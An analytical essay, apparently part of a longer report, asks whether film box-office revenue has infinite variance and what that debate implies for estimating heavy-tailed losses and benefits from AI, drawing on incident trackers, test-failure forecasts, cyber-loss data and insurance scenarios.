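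### The case for infinite variance

De Vany and Walls studied 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996, using cinema revenue from the United States and Canada in constant 1982–84 dollars. The mean was $17.0 million and the median $6.9 million, and 71% of films earned less than the mean. They estimated profit by taking half of a film's cinema revenue as the distributor's share and subtracting the production budget. By that measure, the median film lost $3.8 million, and only about the top fifth broke even.

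A Pareto distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to the films that earned at least $40 million has a tail index α of 1.91, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. For films with a star, meaning someone on one of two industry lists of powerful people, α was 1.72, and for films without one it was 2.26. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the Pareto distribution. One proposed explanation for the power law is that viewers tell others about films they liked, so a film that already has a large audience tends to gain more, and this process leads in the limit to a power law.

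They estimated a tail index of 1.36 for profits above $10 million and concluded that profits are even less predictable than revenues. The estimate is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A film with an average budget of about $12 million needed $44 million in revenue to make a $10 million profit, so the revenue and profit estimates rest on much the same films. Subtracting a fixed cost also lowers the Hill estimate without changing the tail index. If revenue had a tail index of exactly 1.91 and every film cost $12 million, the Hill estimate for profits above $10 million would be about 1.2.

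### An interval that includes 2

De Vany and Walls give no confidence interval for their α of 1.91, but their figures are enough to work one out. They report that about 8% of films, or roughly 160, earned more than $40 million. With k = 160, the standard error α/√k is 0.15, and the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 2.2. Walls (2005), in *Demand stochastics, supply adaptation, and the distribution of film earnings*, counted 206 films above $45 million in the same sample, so the number above $40 million was probably nearer 250. That would narrow the interval to between 1.7 and 2.1, which still includes 2. Neither interval accounts for the choice of $40 million as the threshold.

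The estimates for films with and without stars are even less certain. If the films above $40 million split evenly between the two groups, both intervals would include 2, and the two estimates, 1.72 and 2.26, would differ by only about two standard errors.

The sample also has fewer very large films than a power law would produce. The biggest gross was $245 million. With 206 films above $45 million, a power law with α = 1.91 would put about eight of them above $250 million, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 1,000. Even with α = 2.2, the expected number is nearly five and the chance of none is below 1%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could miss this shortfall. With about 200 films, it rejects a fit only if the observed and fitted cumulative distributions differ by roughly nine percentage points at some value, and the missing films account for about four.

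De Vany and Walls's sample has fewer films at the very highest revenues than a power law would predict, but this doesn't limit how much future films can earn. They cite *Titanic*, released the year after their sample ended, as the kind of event that lies outside past experience.

### Rival distributions

Walls, who had co-written the 1999 paper, rejected the power law in a 2005 paper on the same 2,015 films. He modeled demand as a product of random shocks, in which word of mouth fades and local audiences run out. This gives a stretched exponential distribution, which has finite variance. He sorted the films by revenue and fitted curves to revenue against rank. The stretched exponential explained 91% of the variation in revenue, compared with 79% for a power law with an extra term for curvature and 31% for a plain power law. The stretched exponential's exponent was 0.747, and an exponent of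 1 would give an ordinary exponential.

Fits to ranked data nearly always look good, so the 91% should not count for much. The fitted exponent also changes with the films included, which it would not do if one stretched exponential described them all. It was 0.886 for the 206 hits above $45 million. Walls also reports a theoretical mean of $204 million, which is incompatible with the sample mean of $17 million. The calculation mistakenly uses the regression's intercept instead of its slope. With the slope, the fitted mean is about $13.5 million and the fitted median is $6.9 million, which matches the actual median.

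The power law and the stretched exponential give similar estimates for ordinary hits but very different ones for larger hits. The table shows how many of 2,015 films would be expected to exceed a given revenue under each distribution. The power law has α = 1.91 and starts from the 206 films above $45 million. The stretched exponential is Walls's fit to the hits.

| Revenue above | Power law | Stretched exponential |
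|---|---|---|
| $100m | 45 | 46 |
| $150m | 21 | 13 |
| $250m | 8 | 1 |
| $500m | 2 | 0.005 |

Pan and Sinha (2010), in *The statistical laws of popularity*, reached a third answer with a larger and later sample of 5,222 films released in the United States between 1999 and 2008. They preferred a lognormal, which fitted the films above $8 million in each of the ten years, with p-values between 0.12 and 0.79 on a goodness-of-fit test like the one Clauset and colleagues use. A power law also passed in eight of the ten years, but only for a smaller group of top films, and it failed for the ten years combined and for films in India and Japan. The lognormal would also fail for Japan at the cutoff of 0.1 that Clauset and colleagues recommend, because its p-value there was 0.07.

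Pan and Sinha also found that the full distribution of revenues has two peaks. About 70% of films belong to a group with a median near $100,000, and the other 30% to a group with a median near $31 million. They attribute the peaks to how widely films are released, since most open either in fewer than a hundred cinemas or in several thousand. They argue that earlier work by De Vany and Walls, on about 300 films, rejected the lognormal because it compared the data with a lognormal that has only one peak.

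Voudouris, Gilchrist and colleagues (2012) made the most direct criticism in *Modelling skewness and kurtosis with the BCPE density in GAMLSS*, calling infinite variance "a poorly supported conclusion" and blaming it for the belief that nobody can predict revenue. Their alternative, the Box–Cox power exponential distribution, has separate parameters for the centre, spread, skewness and heaviness of the tails. Slides from GAMLSS (2023), the project that develops their modelling framework, describe the data as 4,031 American openings from 1988 to 1999. They predicted the logarithm of revenue after the first week from first-week revenue, the number of screens and the type of distributor. This is an easier problem than the one De Vany and Walls had in mind, because the forecaster already knows how the film opened.

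### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. De Vany and Walls also fitted a line to log revenue against log rank for all their films. Its slope was −1.825, which implies a tail index of 1/1.825, or 0.55. Taken literally, an index that low would make even the mean infinite. For films that earned more than $40 million, they estimated an index of 1.91. Walls's curved power law fits the 206 hits closely enough (R² of 0.998) to be used in place of the data at higher thresholds, and the Hill estimates it implies keep rising as the threshold increases.

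| Films included | Tail index α |
|---|---|
| All 2,015 films | 0.55 |
| Above $40m | 1.91 |
| Above $45m | about 2.0 |
| Above $100m | about 3 |

The last row is based on only about 44 films and has a standard error of about 0.5. Fitting a straight line to the ranks of the hits gives a different figure, 2.5, because that method weights the films differently.

The same pattern appears in Pan and Sinha's yearly estimates. After conversion to tail indices, α was between 1.1 and 1.9 in the six years when their rule chose a threshold below $60 million, and between 2.5 and 3.0 in the four years when it chose one above $95 million. The variance thus seemed infinite in the years with low thresholds and finite in the years with high ones. A lognormal also produces a rise in estimated α with the threshold, but a smaller one. For Pan and Sinha's upper group of films, the Hill estimate would go from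 1.4 at a threshold of $50 million to 1.9 at $120 million. In *Hollywood blockbusters and long-tailed distributions*, Sinha and Raghavendra found a rank slope close to −½ for the top films of 1997 to 2003, which puts α very close to 2.

*How to make money in film when nobody can predict a hit* (Follows, 2026) analysed the worldwide revenue of 49,834 films and found that the top 1% took 31% of the total and the top 5% took just over 70%. If all the films followed one Pareto distribution, the 31% share would imply an α of about 1.3. But the top 1% are a fifth of the top 5% and took about 44% of that group's revenue, which implies an α of about 2.0.

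Researchers also measure different quantities. Yamamoto (2014), in *A simple view of the heavy-tailed sales distributions*, found no clear power-law tail in the revenue of 665 films released in 2012. But the ratio of revenue to production budget had a very heavy tail, with an index of 1.12 (standard error 0.03) across 3,906 films.

He explains this index with a simple model. Each week a film's income is the previous week's income multiplied by a random factor μ. The factor is usually below 1, since most films fade, but now and then it is well above 1. The film's total is the sum of its weekly incomes, and the model gives the total a power-law tail whose index β satisfies

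E(μ^β) = 1,

where E stands for the average. Yamamoto calculated β from the week-to-week changes of leading films and got values between 1.08 and 1.10, close to the 1.12 that he had measured directly. He warns that the list of budgets is incomplete for cheap films. If the missing films are mostly the unsuccessful ones, which seems likely, the measured tail is heavier than the true one.

Cheap films account for most of the extreme ratios. *The Brothers McMullen* earned 417 times its budget in De Vany and Walls's data, yet its profit was only $3 million. In Follows's much larger example from 2026, *Obsession* cost about $750,000 to make and earned $297 million worldwide, nearly 400 times as much. Its distributor had bought it for around $15 million, so the film earned about 20 times what the distributor paid. An investor who puts equal sums into many cheap films faces a much heavier tail than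 a studio that adds up its films' dollar returns.

Estimates also differ in whether they account for a film's attributes. Walls (2005), in *Modeling Movie Success when 'Nobody Knows Anything'*, regressed the logarithm of revenue on budget, opening screens, stars, genre, rating and year for 1,989 of the same films. He modeled the errors with a symmetric stable distribution and estimated its α at 1.84, with a standard error of 0.04. This is well below 2, and Walls concluded that the variance is infinite even among films with the same attributes.

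The earlier 1.91 describes dollars, while this 1.84 describes errors in the logarithm of dollars, so the second does not confirm the first. If the logarithm of revenue had a power-law upper tail, revenue itself would have an infinite mean, which nobody in this debate believes. A symmetric distribution also gives flops and hits the same tail index, so unexpected flops can lower the estimate.

*Modelling heavy tails and skewness in film returns* (Walls, 2005) fitted a skewed version of Student's t-distribution to the logarithm of film revenue. The tails of this distribution get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. The estimated parameter was 108, which is practically normal, when the model left out the films' attributes, and about 6 when it included them. The attributes account for most of the ordinary differences between films, so the surprises stand out more against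 the smaller spread that remains. The skewness was negative, which means that the flops formed the longer tail on the logarithmic scale.

Stable models that allow skewness also leave open whether the variance is infinite. In *General stable models of the rate of return to Hollywood films*, Walls found that an asymmetric stable law fitted rates of return better than a symmetric one, and let the tail index α vary with budget, stars and screens. A skew-stable regression on worldwide revenue also gives an α between 1 and 2. But a stable fit can give an α below 2 even when the variance is finite.

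Considering how the outcomes arise, as Clauset and colleagues advise, doesn't help much in choosing a distribution for film revenues, because several distributions have plausible mechanisms. De Vany and Walls derive a power law from word of mouth, while Walls derives a stretched exponential from word of mouth that fades. Pan and Sinha derive a lognormal from a series of independent choices by each potential viewer, and Yamamoto derives a power law from week-to-week multiplication.

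On balance, the evidence favours a finite variance for a film's revenue in dollars, because the estimate of α keeps rising with the threshold in several data sets and the largest films earn less than a power law predicts. The case for infinite variance is stronger for revenue divided by budget. Even for revenue in dollars, the tail is heavy enough that a sample standard deviation is a poor guide to how much the next decade's largest hit will earn.

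### What "zero precision" means

De Vany and Walls accept that the mean can be forecast, but claim that the confidence interval around the forecast has no bounds. Bichler and Nitzan (2015), in *Is Hollywood Running Out of Risk?*, quote a blunter version from De Vany's later book, in which the expected revenue of a film is "X plus or minus infinity".

That conclusion follows only if the interval is calculated as a multiple of the standard deviation. An interval based on quantiles is finite even when the variance is infinite. In De Vany and Walls's own table, a quarter of films earned less than $1.2 million and a quarter earned more than $20.6 million, so a forecaster who knew nothing about a new film could have given it an even chance of earning between those amounts. Their power law also gives finite limits. If α is 1.91, 95% of the films that pass $40 million earn less than about $190 million,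 and 99% earn less than about $450 million.

These intervals are wide, and an investor might find them useless for choosing a single film. But they are testable forecasts, and a forecaster can narrow them using what is known about the film. In the same table, the median film with a star earned $32.5 million, compared with $4.9 million for the median film without one. Stars get better projects and larger budgets, so the gap does not measure what a star adds, but it is still useful for prediction.

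Goldman's remark was also milder than the slogan. In the rest of the passage, which Follows quotes, Goldman says that nobody knows *for a certainty* what will work, and adds, "Every time out it's a guess and, if you're lucky, an educated one."

### What was forecastable before release

De Vany and Walls replaced the question "How much will this film earn?" with "Will it earn at least $50 million?" They call such questions well defined even when the variance is infinite, because the answer is a probability between 0 and 1, which the size of the largest hit does not affect.

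They modelled this probability from a film's budget, stars, genre, rating and year, and whether it was a sequel. The model had a pseudo R² of 0.31, meaning it closed 31% of the gap in log-likelihood between a constant forecast and a perfect one. A forecaster who gave every film the same chance would have assigned a geometric mean probability of 74% to what actually happened, and the model assigned 81%. Having a star was associated with a chance of a hit about 13 percentage points higher, and being a sequel with one about 8 points higher.

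The pseudo R² rose to 0.43 when the model also included whether the film opened on at least 2,000 screens and whether it ran for at least ten weeks. The studio knows the number of opening screens in advance, but nobody knows whether a film will last ten weeks until the run is under way, so the 0.43 partly describes success rather than forecasting it. All of these figures come from the films that De Vany and Walls used to fit the model, and they would probably be lower for new films.

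Revenue is also partly predictable. In Walls's stable regression, a 10% higher budget was associated with about 8% higher revenue, and having a star was associated with about 103% higher revenue. Ordinary least squares put the star effect at 138% because it gives more weight to a few extreme films. A studio that used the larger figure to set a star's pay would have overpaid on average. Heavy tails changed the estimates and made the usual error bars unreliable, but revenue was still related to budget and star presence.

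Profit is much harder to predict than revenue. De Vany and Walls's profit regression, which left out the budget, explained only 12% of the variation. Follows, who reviewed forty years of prediction studies, cites a 1999 result in which budget explained 70% of the variation in revenue and 22% in profit. Studios already spend more on films they expect to earn more, so subtracting the budget to get profit removes most of its value for predicting revenue.

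Newer work differs from earlier work more in its methods than in its findings. *Analyzing the Impact of Release Season and Production Budget on Movie Revenue* (2026) tested a machine-learning model on held-out films. Production budget was the strongest driver of predicted revenue, and release timing added almost nothing. Genre and running time each shifted the prediction by only about $2 million on average. According to Follows, the best AI forecasts from 2025 are least accurate on small films, where an outside investor most needs help.

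The benchmark *ECP-Bench* (2026) tests foundation models on films released in 2026. In one task, a model is given a film's attributes but no box-office data, and must predict which of four bands the film's revenue will fall into: below its budget, one to two times the budget, two to ten times, or more than ten times. The top band has no upper limit, so a film that earns 400 times its budget counts the same as one that earns 11 times. Bands like these make the scoring stable but ignore how extreme the largest outcomes are.

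Bichler and Nitzan cite another sign that studios can tell large films from small ones, from James McMahon's 2015 doctoral thesis. McMahon compared the 10% of films that earned the most with the 10% that opened in the most cinemas. Until the late 1980s, the first group's share of total revenue was two to three times the second's. Since the early 2000s, the two shares have been close to equal.

Bichler and Nitzan's conclusion that the big studios have "pretty much run out of risk" goes too far. Studios open films in thousands of cinemas when they expect high revenue, but the wide opening also helps to cause that revenue. The ratio also leaves out what the films cost, and it cannot distinguish a wide release that earns $80 million from one that earns $400 million. It does suggest that studios have become better at predicting which films will be in the top tenth.

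### After the opening weekend

Forecasts become much better once a film has opened. De Vany and Walls report that about 65–70% of films earn the most in their first week, which brings in about 35% of a film's total revenue on average. That share has a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points across films, so estimating the total by multiplying first-week revenue by three would often be badly wrong.

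Derrick, Williams and Scott (2014), in *A two-stage proxy variable approach to estimating movie box office receipts*, predict a film's opening week and the rest of its run separately. The first stage uses public information available before release. The second includes a measure of how the film did in its first week relative to the prediction. A film that beats its forecast has probably pleased its audience, which affects its revenue in later weeks.

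Follows cites a result from 2000 in which adding the opening weekend raised the explained share of total revenue from 45% to 97%. He objects that this is reading a result, not forecasting one. He is right for an investor deciding whether to finance a film, but a forecast made on the first Monday is still useful to a cinema deciding how many screens to keep. The heavy tail matters less at that point because the rough scale of the film's revenue is already known.

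A few forecasts from 2026 illustrate the difference. In *Avengers*, a post on a box-office blog, the blogger compares his predictions for the last weekend of May with the results. He expected *Backrooms* to open at $57 million, but it opened at $81.4 million, 43% higher. He expected *Obsession* to earn $29.5 million in its third weekend, and it earned $27.3 million. The forecasts for older releases in *January 23-25 Box Office Predictions* were similarly close. *Zootopia 2* earned $9.1 million in its eighth weekend against a forecast of $8.6 million, and *The Housemaid* earned $8.5 million in its fifth against $8.9 million. Not all of the same forecaster's later-weekend predictions were good, since he missed the second weekend of *Primate* by a sixth and left another film out of his top five.

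*Two Information Aggregation Mechanisms for Predicting the Opening Weekend Box Office Revenues* presents two ways of pooling what different people know, and both gave useful forecasts of opening weekend revenues.

### Studios and their slates

Sedgwick and Pokorny object in *Somebody Must Know Something!* that if nobody knows anything, it is hard to explain why the same few studios have dominated the industry for almost a century. They argue that the right unit of analysis is a studio's portfolio of films. Between 1988 and 2009, all seven major studios made money on their portfolios, and together they earned a return of 34.4% on films with an average production budget of $43.3 million. In the first half of the period, typically fewer than half of their films were profitable each year, but by 2009, 90% were.

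Much of the gap between these results and those of De Vany and Walls, whose median film lost money, comes from which revenue each study counts. De Vany and Walls counted only cinema revenue in the United States and Canada. Sedgwick and Pokorny include foreign revenue, television, DVDs and streaming, and estimate that around 80% of a film's income comes from outside cinemas. Sedgwick and Pokorny also study only the major studios, which leaves out most of the small independent films that close after a few weeks.

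The portfolio evidence covers only the seven studios that were still large enough to count as majors, so the average leaves out companies that failed after a run of expensive flops. Production costs are estimates, available for just over 70% of the majors' releases. A profitable slate does not show that anyone could pick the hits, because a studio that chose at random from projects with a good average return would also make money in the long run.

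De Vany and Walls would accept much of this, since they end by suggesting that studios choose portfolios of films instead of approving films one at a time. Follows also argues for portfolios, comparing financing one film to gambling and financing many to owning the casino.

Averaging over more films reduces error more slowly when the tail is heavier. At α = 1.91, halving the error in a slate's average takes 4.3 times as many films, close to the 4 times needed with finite variance. At α = 1.12, the index for revenue divided by budget, it takes about 650 times as many. Whether α is just above or just below 2 therefore makes little difference to a studio. An investor who spreads equal stakes over many cheap films depends far more on backing one of the rare hits.

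### How far films resemble AI impacts

Films are close to the best case for forecasting heavy-tailed outcomes. There are thousands of them, and hundreds more appear every year. Distributors report each film's revenue in dollars, and trade publications check the figures. Films are also similar enough that the revenue of one from 1990 is some evidence about the revenue of one from 1995. De Vany and Walls found that the relation between rank and revenue changed little over most of that period, although budgets and advertising grew.

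Harms and benefits from AI mostly lack these advantages. Serious incidents are fewer, and a stolen database, a faulty medical answer and a disrupted power grid have no common unit until someone assigns one. Many effects never receive a price. AI systems also change from year to year, so old incidents may come from a different distribution than new ones. Economists with 2,015 carefully priced films could not settle whether α was above or below 2, so a short and mixed record of AI incidents is unlikely to settle the question for AI.

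The heavy tail in film also consists of gains, and a studio can lose no more than it spent on making and marketing a film. With AI harms, the extreme outcomes are losses, often to people who never chose the risk, and no budget caps them in advance. Within a few days of a film's opening, forecasters can tell roughly how much it will earn, before most of the money has come in. Some AI harms, such as a slowly spreading fault that engineers can measure, may give similar early signs, but others, such as a single large cyberattack, may be over before anyone can revise the forecast.

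## Which AI impacts may have tails this heavy

Nobody appears to have published a tail index for losses caused by AI systems. Records of AI incidents are recent, and most rate severity on a short scale instead of measuring it in money. Researchers have estimated tail indices for related quantities, such as losses from cyberattacks and the returns on new drugs. Many of these estimates are below 1, which would make even the mean infinite, but several are based on weaker data than a reader would assume from the figures.

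### What incident records show

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a public record of harms involving AI and other automated systems. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, including financial, physical and privacy harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

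The ratings rank incidents but don't measure how much worse a 5 is than a 4, so they can't give a tail index. If the remaining 322 incidents all have ratings of 2 to 4 (some may in fact have a 0), then 332 incidents are at level 2 or higher and 10 are at level 5, a drop by a factor of 33 over three levels. If each level represents ten times the loss of the level below, the tail index is about 0.5 and the mean is infinite. If the loss doubles with each level, the index is about 1.7, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. If the loss grows by half with each level, the index is about 2.9 and both are finite.

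In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that incidents are becoming rarer per use but potentially more costly. Between 2023 and 2025, their index of incidents roughly doubled each year while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

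Trout and colleagues' evidence on severity is a series of cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false claims by Google's AI search feature that had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of millions. They conclude that the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. They also think the distribution could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling the worst outcomes, but they do not estimate a tail index.

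The largest loss on record also rises as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution stays the same. With α = 1.5, four times as many incidents make the expected largest loss about 2.5 times as large. That increase is far too small to explain a jump from the price of one airline ticket to tens of millions of dollars, but the airline ticket case was not the largest automated failure of its time. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses that loss to anchor the upper tail of its pricing model. EconoFact reports that in 2025 a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Whether the worst losses are growing therefore depends partly on whether trading software and driver assistance count as AI.

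### Failures measured in tests

Developers can also measure how often a system fails in tests, where samples are much larger than any incident record. Jones and colleagues (2025) score each test input by how close the system comes to failing on it, for example by the probability of a harmful reply. They plot the highest scores on a scale where an exponential tail is a straight line, and fit a line to them. They then extend the line to forecast the worst score among the far larger number of inputs that the system will receive in use.

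Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried this on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and compared it with 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

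A forecast of this kind comes out too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, or if the system will receive a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

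These scores measure how close a system comes to failing, not how much harm a failure does. A probability can't exceed 1, so its variance is always finite. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) write the expected harm from an AI agent as the product of the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the "blast radius", or how much the action can reach. If these factors are independent, the product has the tail index of its heaviest-tailed factor. Losses can therefore have infinite variance even when the failure scores don't, as long as the blast radius has a power-law tail with an index below 2.

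The blast radius could plausibly be very uneven. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three AI model providers, so a fault in one model could affect a large share of users at once. But nobody has estimated how the blast radius is distributed. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters and describe fitting them to data as the central open problem.

### Cyber losses

Among harms for which researchers have a large record of monetary losses, cyber incidents are the most similar to AI harms. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) uses a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 events, under 3%, had both a known loss and the company details needed for the analysis. For most types of event, the Hill estimates of α were below 0.5.

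A single case can account for most of the losses in a category. In Malavasi and colleagues' data, the 113 cases of unauthorised collection of personal data have a median loss of $0.45 million and a mean of $54.7 million. The standard deviation and skewness they report imply that one loss of about $5 billion makes up roughly four-fifths of the total.

Estimates below 0.5 may overstate how heavy the tail is, because a very spread-out lognormal can also produce them. Across 719 malicious data breaches, the mean loss is 47 times the median. A lognormal with that ratio would give a Hill estimate of about 0.45 for the top half of the losses, 0.76 for the top tenth and 1.06 for the top hundredth.

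Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 with a language model and found over 150 cyber events that each hit more than one organisation. Policy limits cap the losses recorded in claims, so they measured each event by its number of victims, weighted to adjust for how many claims they had from each year. The tail index was 0.74, so an event at least ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

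The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test that Clauset and colleagues recommend, with a p-value of 0.52. A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly better, though not significantly. If the power law is right, the mean number of victims is almost certainly infinite, which happens when the tail index is 1 or less. Even if only 50 events lay above the threshold, the 95% interval for the index would run from 0.53 to 0.95.

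The mean loss can be finite even if the mean number of victims is infinite. If the number of victims has a tail index of 0.74 and the loss from an event is proportional to the number of victims raised to the power b, the tail index of losses is 0.74/b. With b = 0.7, the index is 1.06, which is above 1, so the mean loss is finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, which suggests that b could be below 1.

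They also extrapolate to an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, the attack on users of the MOVEit file-transfer software. They estimate that such an event would occur about once in 206 years and cost up to $200 billion. The 206 years is an average over resampled data sets, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging return periods makes the event seem too rare, because a few light-tailed fits with enormous return periods pull the average up. Averaging the annual probabilities would give a shorter period.

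Historical losses provide a partial check on the fitted law, which predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. Taking MOVEit's loss as $1 billion, Henderson and colleagues count nine events of $10 billion or more in the 28 years from 1998 to 2026. They point out that 82% of the historical losses fell between 1998 and 2004, and that victim numbers match losses only roughly. Even so, the comparison suggests that the extrapolation is more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it.

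Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected other published estimates. Several concern losses that resemble what AI systems might cause.

| Quantity | Published tail index |
|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, by line of business | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Frauds detected in companies | 0.65 |
| Cost overruns in IT projects | 1 or below |
| Losses from nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
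| Deaths in pandemics | below 1 |

Chen and Wang chose these examples to illustrate models with infinite means, so the examples are not a fair sample of all losses. Some of the estimates are also uncertain, since six of the eight for banks were below 1 but only two were significantly so. Still, forecasters of losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks have good reason to expect a tail index below 2 and to take seriously the possibility that it is below 1.

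### Why a loss record can mislead

A short record probably doesn't contain the losses that matter most. If incidents are independent and their distribution stays the same, the largest of the next 1,000 losses has a 91% chance of exceeding the largest of the first 100, whatever that distribution is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

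Under-reporting can change the estimated tail index as well as the number of recorded incidents. Companies avoid disclosing cyberattacks to protect their reputations, and Malavasi and colleagues attribute an apparent fall in cyber events after 2016 partly to reporting delays. If the same share of losses goes unreported at every size, the tail index stays the same. But large losses are harder to hide. If each tenfold increase in size doubles the chance that a loss is recorded, the recorded index is 0.3 lower than the true one, so a true index of 1.5 would look like 1.2. If companies hide their worst losses instead, the recorded tail looks too light.

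AI systems also change faster than the record of losses grows. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, and they expect models based on past losses to lag behind. If α stays at 1.5 while every loss doubles in size each year, the chance that an incident exceeds a given large threshold grows by a factor of 2.8 each year. An estimate of that chance from a record with an average age of two years would then be about eight times too low.

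Past losses are an especially poor guide to deliberate attacks, because attackers choose their targets and methods. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The restriction gave defenders time to patch their systems. Losses recorded before such models existed came only from attacks with earlier tools, and they can't show how many attacks using the new models defenders will prevent.

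Defenders' reactions can also make the worst outcomes less severe than extrapolation suggests. Henderson and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, destructive malware that spread in 2017. As news of it travelled, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers. If larger attacks provoke stronger reactions, the tail may become thinner beyond the largest recorded loss.

### Loss estimates built from scenarios

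Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate a loss distribution without a historical record. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events from the last group into the second. Insurance underwriters, working separately, then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats with new scenarios.

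In their mathematical model, catastrophes happen at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The rate and the sizes both come from the scenarios. The following example uses invented figures.

| Scenario (invented) | Loss | Chance per year | Share of expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage at a major AI provider | $1 billion | 1 in 20 | $50 million |
| Malware that spreads through many companies | $20 billion | 1 in 200 | $100 million |
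| Attack on a country's infrastructure | $250 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $125 million |

The expected annual loss is $275 million, and the worst scenario contributes the most. Between the smallest loss and the largest, the probability of losing at least a given amount falls roughly as a power law with an index of 0.85. The expected loss is very sensitive to the probability that is hardest to judge. If the underwriters gave the third scenario a chance of 1 in 500, the expected loss would rise to $650 million.

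A list of scenarios always has a finite variance, because it implicitly gives zero probability to any loss larger than the worst one listed. The writers may have failed to imagine worse events, so the method can't settle whether the true tail is heavy.

The United States already runs part of such a process for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes this process and proposes a similar one for AI catastrophes. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario and asks insurers to estimate their losses from it. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a malware attack on a large cloud provider, whose service returns within a week. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of them respond. In one modelled case, an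 attack on nuclear power plants caused total losses of more than $240 billion.

As they describe it, the Treasury asks what an attack would cost but not how likely it is, so an AI version would fill in only the loss column of the table above. Loss estimates can also differ widely. Henderson and colleagues report that earlier studies of extreme cyberattacks used different methods and estimated losses between 0.2% and 2% of GDP.

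Carpenter and his co-authors expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, since underwriters would give little weight to implausible stories. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that detailed scenarios could instead make underwriters overestimate risks, because people often judged a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that had to be true whenever the detailed one was. This is a good reason to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, as *Dark Speculation* recommends.

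### The value of innovations and firms

Heavy tails also matter for AI's benefits, since much of their value may come from a few discoveries, products or companies. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) puts the tail index for the value of new drugs at about 2/3, which would make the mean infinite. That estimate rests on few data points, because the underlying data group the drugs into ten classes by value. The paper also reports that a study of about 800 high-value patents strongly rejected a power law for the whole sample and found that a lognormal fit most closely. It describes the shape of the extreme tail as a delicate statistical problem.

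Chen and Wang list an estimate below 1 for the returns on some technological innovations and estimates of about 1 for company sizes. None of these estimates covers AI products or AI companies separately.

Forecasts of what more research would bring depend heavily on whether α is below 1. *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* shows that if sales per product have a tail index below 1, a company that launches more products sells more per product. Typical total sales from n products grow as n^(1/α), because more attempts reach further into the tail. With α = 2/3, a hundred times as many products would typically bring in a thousand times the sales. If the mean were finite, sales would grow about a hundredfold once n was large. If an AI system multiplied the number of new drugs by a hundred, forecasts of its benefits could therefore differ greatly between two distributions that fit past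 drugs almost equally well.

### Growth models that reach infinity

Some models of economic growth produce infinite output on a particular date. They assume that a larger economy grows faster, because it has more people, ideas or machines to improve its technology. If output Y grows according to

dY/dt = c · Y^(1+ε), with ε above 0,

then the growth rate is c · Y^ε, which rises with output, and the solution is

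Y(t) = [ε c (T − t)]^(−1/ε).

Output becomes infinite at time T. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind, with ε = 1, to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that they evidently chose the date as a joke, and that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

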